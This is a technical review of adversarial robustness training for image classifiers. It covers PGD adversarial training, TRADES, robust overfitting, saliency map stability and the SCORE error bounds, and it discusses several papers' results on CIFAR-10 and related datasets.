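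In the result for Gaussian noise, the model's gradient aligns with the opposite of the score, so the result does not fill this gap. Srinivas and colleagues note that people can synthesise images of a class by repeatedly following a robust network's gradient. This should work only if the gradient points towards typical images of the class, not away from them. Pang and colleagues say that their explanations are not conclusive.

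Srinivas and colleagues prove that for very small Gaussian noise, the share of a model's sensitivity that is off-manifold equals the share of its squared gradient that is off-manifold. If the gradient has length 3 in the on-manifold directions and 1 in the off-manifold directions, both shares are 1/10. A penalty that mainly removes the off-manifold part therefore leaves a gradient made up of natural variations in the image, which people may find meaningful for that reason. This explanation does not require the network to have learned the true gradient.

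They tested the idea by comparing network gradients with the score estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. As this account predicts, excessively robust networks had less meaningful gradients and lower accuracy. In another test, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

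The comparison with the diffusion model is indirect because the gradient of the best possible classifier is unknown, and the diffusion model's score describes how typical an image is rather than how its label probabilities change. A close match suggests that the classifier's gradient looks natural, but it does not show that the gradient has the right size.

### Stability of saliency maps

People use input gradients to explain a network's decisions. A saliency map colours each pixel by the derivative of the predicted label's raw score, or logit, with respect to that pixel. Such a map is stable if the gradient changes little between similar inputs, so its stability depends on curvature. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, make this precise for a one-layer model $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where w is a vector of weights:

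$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

A network can have nearly constant predictions and still have a gradient that changes direction quickly, so a small gradient does not guarantee a stable map.

They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three datasets: photographs of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. They first added Gaussian noise too weak to change the predicted label, and found that the maps of adversarially trained networks kept their structure better. They then measured relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest result among nearby inputs with the same predicted label. Lower values mean more stable maps. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable. A third type of network, with a filter that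 blurs its internal features, recovered some of the lost stability.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST | Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
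| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the logits barely move. The measure may account for part of this result, because it divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. Suppose the maps of two networks both change by 20%, while the logits change by 2 in the ordinary network and by 1 in the robust one. The ratios are then 0.1 and 0.2, so the robust network looks half as stable although its map changed no more. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original value. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2, and sparse maps contain many pixels close to zero.

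The two findings are therefore compatible. Adversarial training makes saliency maps steadier when the input changes by a given amount, but less steady relative to the change in the output. The increase on CIFAR-10 is also only about 9%, and it comes from networks trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1, roughly three times the usual 8/255.

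## Training for invariance

Because nobody can compute the standard robust error of a neural network exactly, adversarial training uses an estimate. It attacks each training image, treats the result as the worst point in B(x), and adjusts the model to lower the loss there.

### One step of adversarial training

The training program takes a small batch of images, often 128 or 256. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it then does the following:

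1. It adds a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to every colour value.
2. It computes how the loss for the stored label responds to each value, and moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It projects the image back into B(x), which means that any value more than 8/255 from the original returns to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to the range. It carries out steps 2 and 3 ten times.
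4. It holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on them.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that researchers also use for testing. With step size α, learning rate η and the projection $\Pi_{B(x)}$, the procedure is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^{10}, y)$$

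Suppose the random shift moves a red value from 120 to 123, and raising the value always raises the loss. The attack then moves it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection cuts 129 back to 128. The attack uses only the sign of each derivative because, for small changes, the loss rises most when every value moves as far as allowed, even if its derivative is small.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Seven steps can move a pixel value by at most 14 on the 0-to-255 scale, while ten can move it across the full range of 16. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations for the images to each training batch, which ordinarily needs only one, for the weights.

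The label y is the same at every step, so this procedure trains for invariance. Each update also treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient computed with the exact worst point held fixed gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. If two points in B(x) have losses of 1.0 and 1.1 and PGD finds only the one with 1.0, the update may lower the loss there and raise it at the other point. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell consistently, but they measured it with the same kind of attack.

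### What the attack can miss

The loss has many peaks within B(x), and PGD climbs only one near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were about as far apart as random points in B(x), but their heights were similar, and no run found an unusually high one. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher peaks. They note that isolated higher peaks could still exist where gradients rarely lead, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

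Longer attacks find more failures. Their CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% accurate against 20, and AutoAttack later reduced its leaderboard figure to 44.04%.

Training against a weak attack can leave a network unprotected against stronger ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction of the signed gradient, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks can overfit to the narrow range of perturbations this produces. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.16% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% against PGD.

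Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against a strong attack learned to give the same answer to every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. A model that gives each of ten labels a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 2.30, it can do no better than this constant output.

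### TRADES

Adversarial training asks for constant and correct predictions through a single loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two demands. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y|x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\right)\right]$$

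The clean loss, $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, compares the model's prediction on the original image with the true label. The KL penalty needs no labels, like the very similar penalty of Miyato and colleagues. It compares two of the model's own predictions, so it is zero whenever they are the same, even if both are wrong.

The attack also changes, and now searches for the point where the prediction differs most from the prediction at x, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. It cannot start at x, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and so has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it at x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

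The weight β sets how much the model should give up in fit to the labels for more constant predictions. The earlier two-input example, with true probabilities of "cat" of 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b, shows its effect. Minimising the TRADES objective there gives the following predictions:

| β | Probability of "cat" at a | Probability of "cat" at b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
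| 1 | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.012 |

At β = 6, a common setting, the best model is almost identical to the constant model that minimises the standard robust error. TRADES can approach the true distribution only by weakening its robustness penalty.

On real images, a larger β lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On handwritten digits, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The hard label never changes in the two-input example, so that example cannot account for the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

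Zhang and colleagues motivate TRADES with an example in which hard labels do change. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, whose correct labels alternate between 0 and 1. As in the earlier cat and dog example, the standard robust error is 100% for a perfect classifier and 50% for a constant one. As β increases from zero towards infinity, the TRADES solution moves from the perfect classifier to the constant one.

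### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. They call this robust overfitting. By contrast, deep networks in ordinary training can usually train until they fit their data perfectly without getting much worse on new data.

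Stopping training early reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% for a CIFAR-10 model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, almost exactly the leaderboard's 0.5. Rice and colleagues found that with early stopping, the original PGD method performed as well under attack as the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress since 2018 may therefore have come from comparing new methods with an overfitted baseline.

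The effect appears closely tied to how the learning rate is lowered during training. Pang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the labels that the training enforces. Researchers usually test the model under attack after each pass through the data and keep the version that performs best. How reliably this identifies the most robust version depends on the strength of the attack.

### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

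Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed. They used CIFAR-100, β = 3 and the usual ten-step attack with step size 2/255. Some runs produced a model whose apparent robustness was largely illusory. The table compares one such run with a normal one.

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
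|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, breaks far more of the unstable model's predictions than PGD does. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. The unstable model scores higher than the other model on clean images and under PGD, so anyone choosing between the two by PGD would pick it despite this weakness.

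The instability of some TRADES training runs has been traced to the KL penalty. Adversarial training holds the label fixed while the attack tries to move the prediction away from it. The penalty in TRADES instead compares the model's predictions on clean and attacked images, and training can reduce the measured difference between them by making the attack fail. In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones. Sudden jumps in the gradient came from the penalty, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady.

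Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. With a batch size of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none of ten at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Instability was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at the higher values.

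Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, but the three at β = 3 and the three at β = 6 were stable. The instability is a serious concern for small values of β on datasets with many labels, and less of a concern for the common setting of β = 6 on CIFAR-10.

To detect the problem during training, they measure how much further the attack could still raise the loss if the loss were linear around the attacked image x':

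$$\max_{x'' \in B(x)} \,(x''-x')\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)$$

A value of zero means the attack has converged, at least locally, and a high value means it is having trouble converging. When the value exceeds a threshold, their program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches, which forces a large update and moves the model out of the problematic region. The program also does not save any version of the model with a high value. With the same seeds, these changes raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

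### When constancy and accuracy pull apart

Even when the attack works, requiring constant predictions can interfere with learning the labels. Suppose a TRADES model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at the attacked point x'. The KL penalty raises the log-odds of the correct label at x' with a strength of 0.30, but also lowers them at x with a strength of 0.16. The clean loss raises them at x with a strength of 0.10. At β = 1, the model therefore becomes less confident in its correct prediction at x. At β = 6, the penalty lowers the log-odds at x nearly ten times as strongly as the clean loss raises them.

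Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied this conflict in a related method. Their invariance penalty compares a network's internal features for clean and attacked images, while separate losses train the network to classify both. The gradients of the penalty and the classification losses conflicted for more than 40% of the network's parameters, pushing them in opposing directions.

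Their remedy uses a stop-gradient operation to treat the clean features as constants, so the penalty moves the attacked features towards the clean ones but not the reverse. They also changed batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so they gave each kind its own normalisation layers during training. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10.

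| Change to the method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone removed most of the conflict but slightly lowered both accuracies, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the stop-gradient also weakens the invariance penalty, which lets clean and attacked features drift apart and makes shared normalisation less suitable. When they tested their finished network with the normalisation layers meant for clean images, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

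The finished method, AR-AT, adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, and applies the penalty at several layers. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% accuracy on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On ImageNette, it reached 88.66% and 59.28%, compared with 79.21% and 53.98% for TRADES.

A modified version of TRADES gives more direct evidence about the trade-off. With the stop-gradient and separate normalisation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed. The modified version also trains on attacked images with their labels, but removing either the stop-gradient or the separate normalisation eliminated most or all of the gain. At least part of the loss of clean accuracy under TRADES can therefore be avoided without abandoning invariance.

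However, these changes do more than improve the optimisation. In the two-input example, applying the stop-gradient to the TRADES penalty changes the best predictions at β = 1 from 0.785 and 0.725 to exactly 0.80 and 0.70. These are closer to the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the change also weakens the smoothing. The most invariant features also did not give the best results. With the unmodified penalty, clean and attacked features had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, higher than under any of the main methods Waseda and colleagues compared, but the network separated the classes less clearly.

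No single objective gives both the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues list 16 CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-34-10, a larger network. Among these, AR-AT with weights averaged over training has the highest sum of the two accuracies, with 90.06% clean and 54.03% under AutoAttack. A variant of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 57.10%. Both AutoAttack accuracies are far below the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's survey, probably mostly because of differences in network size and training data.

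### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Some recent methods keep the stored label as the target but aim for probabilistic robustness instead of robustness at the worst point in B(x). Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a randomly drawn perturbation. In 2025, Yi Zhang and colleagues proposed AT-PR, which changes the attack in adversarial training to search for wide regions of high loss rather than the point of highest loss.

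Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir published another such method, Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), in 2026. Its attack adds random noise at each step and penalises distance from the original image without enforcing a fixed budget. PAT then gives high-loss examples slightly less weight in the update. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | Random perturbations, scale 0.1 | Random perturbations, scale 0.2 |
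|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT is the most robust to random perturbations, but it scores 13 points lower against PGD than ordinary adversarial training. This tradeoff may be good for a system that faces sensor noise, but it is poor for one that faces an attacker.

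Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir base PAT on a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and train the model to raise part of that bound. That part equals a constant minus a multiple of the average cross-entropy under random noise, so maximising it exactly would be the same as training on noisy images.

The practical version instead weights each example in proportion to exp(−0.001 × loss), where 0.001 is the value the researchers suggest, so examples with losses of 0.1 and 5 differ in weight by only about 0.5%. Without the weights, accuracy under random perturbations of scale 0.2 was 79.81%, which suggests that most of the improvement over PGD training comes from the different attack. The reported benefit of the weights is larger on CIFAR-100 with a bigger network, where they raised this accuracy from 63.98% to 67.12%. Such a small reweighting seems unlikely to have so large an effect, and the researchers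 do not report the variation between runs.

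## Training for equivariance by bounding the error

Adversarial training can search B(x) for a point where the model does badly because the target, the stored label, stays fixed as the input changes. Under SCORE the target changes with the input, and for real images nobody knows how it changes. Pang and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on SCORE. This bound is the standard robust error plus a constant, so it is not obvious that their method trains for equivariance.

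### Why SCORE resists a direct attack

To search B(x) under SCORE, PGD would need the gradient of the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's prediction at the same point, which is

$$\sum_y p_d(y|x)\left[-\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)+\nabla_x\log p_d(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_d(y|x)}{p_\theta(y|x)}\right]$$

We can compute the model's gradient, $\nabla_x\log p_\theta$, but we have no formula for the gradient of the true label distribution, $\nabla_x\log p_d$, except in artificial problems.

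Leaving out the true distribution's term can send the attack the wrong way. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at some point, the model's is 0.6, and both rise at the same rate r in some direction. The model's term contributes −1.25r to the slope of the divergence, so an attack that used only this term would move backwards. The true distribution's term contributes 1.79r, which makes the total 0.54r, so the error grows in the forward direction.

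A correct search would not be enough either, because adjusting the weights requires the true label distribution at the point the search finds. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing gradient with generative models, but the estimates varied too much to be useful in training.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

Their way round the problem is to measure both errors with a distance D, such as the $\ell_1$ distance, instead of KL divergence. A distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any x' in B(x), the true distribution at x, the true distribution at x' and the model's prediction at x' then form a triangle, and no side of it is longer than the other two together:

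$$D\left(p_d(\cdot|x'),p_\theta(\cdot|x')\right)\le D\left(p_d(\cdot|x'),p_d(\cdot|x)\right)+D\left(p_d(\cdot|x),p_\theta(\cdot|x')\right)$$

The left side is what SCORE measures, and the last term is what the standard robust error measures. The remaining term does not involve the model. Its average worst case is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\left(p_d(\cdot|x),p_d(\cdot|x')\right)\right]$$

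The constant C measures how much the true label distribution varies within B(x). The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so taking the worst x' for each term and averaging over x gives $R_{\text{SCORE}}\le R_{\text{Madry}}+C$. The same steps for the other two sides of the triangle give $R_{\text{Madry}}\le R_{\text{SCORE}}+C$ and $C\le R_{\text{Madry}}+R_{\text{SCORE}}$. Together, these make up Theorem 1 of Pang and colleagues:

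$$|R_{\text{Madry}}-C|\le R_{\text{SCORE}}\le R_{\text{Madry}}+C$$

Pang and colleagues expect C to be larger for more complex datasets, but nobody can compute it for photographs. In the example with two inputs, a and b, the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. The $\ell_1$ distance between the two distributions is 0.3 + 0.3, so C is 0.6.

| Probability of "cat" at a and b | Standard robust error | SCORE | Range allowed by Theorem 1 |
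|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 (true distribution) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 to 1.2 |

The model gets steadily flatter from the first row to the fourth. SCORE falls with the standard error until the standard error reaches C. Below C, any further reduction in the standard error raises SCORE by the same amount.

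The upper bound is 0.9 for the constant model and 1.2 for the true distribution, so minimising it means choosing the constant model, even though the true distribution has a SCORE of zero. Pang and colleagues compare their approach to variational learning, which also optimises a bound. But variational methods usually include an auxiliary distribution that training can adjust to tighten the bound. Here the gap comes from C, which training cannot change.

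A standard error equal to C also doesn't show that a model is right. The model that answers 0.45 at both inputs has a standard error of 0.6, the same as the true distribution, but its SCORE is 0.9 and its hard label is wrong at both inputs. Moving the answer from 0.50 to 0.75 at both inputs lowers both the standard error and the SCORE, even though the standard error is below C throughout. Theorem 1 only rules out a SCORE below C minus the standard error.

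### Squares, KL divergence and TRADES

Distances turned out to train poorly, so Pang and colleagues extended the result to increasing convex functions of a distance. Their Theorem 2 is

$$|R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}}-C|\le\phi^{-1}\left(R^{\phi\circ D}_{\text{Madry}}\right)$$

where φ is the function, for example squaring, and $\phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The proof adds two facts to Theorem 1: the same x' maximises a distance and its square, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. For squared error, SCORE in $\ell_2$ distance is therefore at most C plus the square root of the standard error. The constant model in the example has a squared error of 0.045, whose root is 0.212. C is now 0.424, so the bound is 0.636, while the model's actual SCORE is 0.212.

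KL divergence is not a distance, but Pinsker's inequality connects it to one. Half the squared $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions never exceeds their KL divergence, so

$$|R^{\ell_1}_{\text{SCORE}}-C|\le\sqrt{2R_{\text{Madry}}}$$

This corollary weakens the case for changing the loss. Ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the KL version of the standard error, already minimises the same kind of upper bound on SCORE. The theory gives no reason to expect squared error to do better.

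Theorem 3 extends the argument to TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty, weighted by β, on changes in the prediction. If a distance replaces KL divergence in both parts and β is at least 1, then

$$R_{\text{Madry}}\le R_{\text{TRADES}}\le(1+2\beta)R_{\text{Madry}}$$

Both inequalities again come from the triangle inequality. At β = 6, one objective can be 13 times the other, and the two can rank models differently, although Pang and colleagues call them equivalent. In the two-input example, the model that answers 0.80 and 0.70 has a lower standard error than the one that answers 0.50 twice (0.4 compared with 0.5), but a much higher TRADES loss at β = 6 (1.4 compared with 0.5).

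### A standard error that is too low

Pang and colleagues use Theorem 1 to explain robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training. On their one-dimensional problem, they trained a network to minimise the standard robust error in $\ell_2$ distance. This error and SCORE both fell for roughly the first 100 steps. Once the standard robust error had dropped to about 0.12, which was also the approximate value of C, SCORE began to rise while the standard robust error kept falling. With KL divergence, SCORE began to rise when the standard robust error was about equal to that of the true distribution. They conclude that training should stop before the standard robust error gets too low.

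This shows that training can over-smooth a model, but robust overfitting seems to be a different problem. In the experiments of Rice, Wong and Kolter, the loss on attacked test images rose when measured against their stored labels. That loss estimates the standard robust error, which keeps falling in the one-dimensional experiment while a different error rises. Theorem 1 concerns averages over the whole data distribution, so it can't explain a gap between training and test images.

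On this account, more data should also make no difference, because C does not depend on the sample size. Yet *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding images from a good generator eliminates robust overfitting. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) found that blanking out random patches of the training images reduced the drop in a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy between its best and final versions from 6.81 points to 2.03. Both results suggest that networks overfit because they memorise a limited set of images. Over-smoothing may still contribute, but the one-dimensional experiment doesn't show how much.

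### Squared error in place of KL divergence

Pang and colleagues keep the attack and training loop of ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, but replace KL divergence with squared error. They still use the stored label as the target because the true distribution at x is unknown.

They also try clipping the loss, at 0.4 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.3 for TRADES. The threshold is presumably a floor, so that a loss below it no longer changes the model, because, according to the theory, the error shouldn't be pushed too low. With ten labels, a squared error of 0.4 means that the correct label has a probability between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. A floor at that level would stop training from pushing the correct label's probability much higher. The thresholds look like tuned settings, because they differ between the two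 methods, while C depends only on the data and B(x).

None of this makes the target follow the true distribution. Because C is constant, the same model minimises both the upper bound and the standard robust error, so the method still trains for invariance. In the two-input example, predicting 0.75 at both inputs uniquely minimises the standard robust error, whether it uses squared error or KL divergence. For TRADES at β = 6, the best predictions are 0.756 and 0.744 with squared error, almost the same as the 0.757 and 0.745 with KL divergence. Lowering β to 3 has a larger effect, nearly doubling the difference between the two predictions from 0.012 to 0.023.

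A model trained this way could end up closer to the true distribution if clipping or early stopping keeps training from reaching the minimum, or if β is small. Squared error might also help for reasons unrelated to equivariance. The experiments need to separate these possibilities.

### Eight losses compared

Pang and colleagues first used ordinary adversarial training to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight losses, at three initial learning rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten steps of PGD. JS is Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence whose square root is a distance.

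| Loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ distance | 58.51 / 43.87 | 64.88 / 46.77 | 70.02 / 47.76 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | 58.34 / 43.71 | 59.75 / 45.02 | 65.65 / 46.36 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 75.91 / 52.16 | 77.98 / 52.74 | 78.45 / 51.13 |
| JS distance | 53.06 / 40.08 | 55.27 / 41.86 | 68.50 / 46.49 |
| JS divergence | 79.41 / 51.75 | 81.27 / 51.85 | 80.12 / 49.10 |
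| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | 79.87 / 50.96 | 81.49 / 52.00 | 81.26 / 47.51 |
| KL divergence | 82.74 / 53.02 | 83.21 / 51.52 | 82.65 / 47.45 |
| Squared error | 80.59 / 54.63 | 83.38 / 54.01 | 81.43 / 51.13 |

Models trained with the four distances, the losses to which Theorem 1 applies directly, have the lowest clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the distances' "sublinear property". Another likely reason is that a model can reduce its average distance from the stored labels by being overconfident. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.6. A model that answers 0.6 has an average $\ell_1$ distance of 0.96 from the stored labels, while a model that answers 1.0 has an average of only 0.8. A score is proper if, for labels drawn at random from a distribution, a model gets the best average score by reporting that distribution. Squared error is proper, and in this example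 it averages 0.48 for the answer 0.6 and 0.8 for the answer 1.0. KL divergence to a stored label is the same as cross-entropy, which is also proper.

The results in the table roughly fit this explanation. The $\ell_2$ distance is also improper, but with ten labels it rewards complete certainty less often than the $\ell_1$ distance does, and it performs better. The squared $\ell_1$ distance and JS divergence are not exactly proper for ten labels, but they distort the answer much less than the $\ell_1$ distance does, and they perform nearly as well as the proper losses.

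Optimisation also matters. When the target is a stored label, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is exactly half the $\ell_1$ distance, so both have the same best model. But at a learning rate of 0.05, clean accuracy is 59.75% with $\ell_\infty$ and 64.88% with $\ell_1$. This five-point gap must come from how training proceeds. Clean accuracy with all four distances was also still rising at the lowest learning rate.

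The table below shows how hard each of three losses pushes up the log-odds of the correct label in a two-label problem.

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | $\ell_1$ distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.036 |

Cross-entropy has its largest gradients on images that the model gets badly wrong. Squared error has almost no gradient on those images and a smaller one on images that the model already gets right, so training concentrates on the uncertain ones. This could plausibly improve robustness by discouraging the network from memorising the images it gets badly wrong, without changing what it should predict at x'. Pang and colleagues make the related point that the gradients of KL divergence may focus on unlearned examples.

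### Five runs under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues then trained the same network five times with each of six methods. They set the initial learning rate to 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL divergence, and used β = 6 for TRADES with both losses. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
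| | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16% | 49.63 ± 0.17% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |
| | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14% | 49.57 ± 0.28% |

In ordinary adversarial training, squared error adds one point of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy about the same. In TRADES, it adds two points of clean accuracy, but the gain under AutoAttack is within the variation between runs. These improvements are real but small, and they require no extra computation. They are probably not an artefact of gradient masking, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which helps to expose it. Accuracy also fell to zero when Pang and colleagues raised the budget of PGD attacks on their larger squared-error models, as it should if gradients are not masked.

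Clipping adds little. It raises clean accuracy by at most 0.67 points, in ordinary adversarial training, and robust accuracy by 0.22 and 0.13 points. The theory suggests that KL training should benefit from clipping too, but there are no results for KL divergence with clipping. Every model also used early stopping, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

The TRADES result needs a further check because β may not have the same effect with both losses. In the earlier example, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x', using squared error in both parts lowers the strength of the penalty at x from 0.16β to 0.11β and the strength of the clean loss from 0.10 to 0.036. A fair comparison would vary β for each loss and compare their robustness at the same clean accuracy.

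### What β contributes

In a larger experiment, Pang and colleagues did vary β for squared error. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a million images generated by a diffusion model, using TRADES without clipping.

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

Lowering β from 6 to 3 raises clean accuracy by about two points and leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had found that a lower β reduces robustness, but they used smaller networks and no generated images. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and the extra data. These might help KL divergence in the same way, but Pang and colleagues did not test it with the same values of β.

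Pang and colleagues' baseline is a defence that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021. On the same network, its clean accuracy is 85.97% and its robust accuracy is 60.73%, so squared error at β = 3 appears to gain 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues do not give the baseline's β. *SORA* (2026) gives 6 as the value originally recommended for TRADES on CIFAR-10. If the baseline used 6, squared error at the same β gained only 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 0.05 points of robust accuracy, and about three quarters of the 2.6-point gain came from lowering β.

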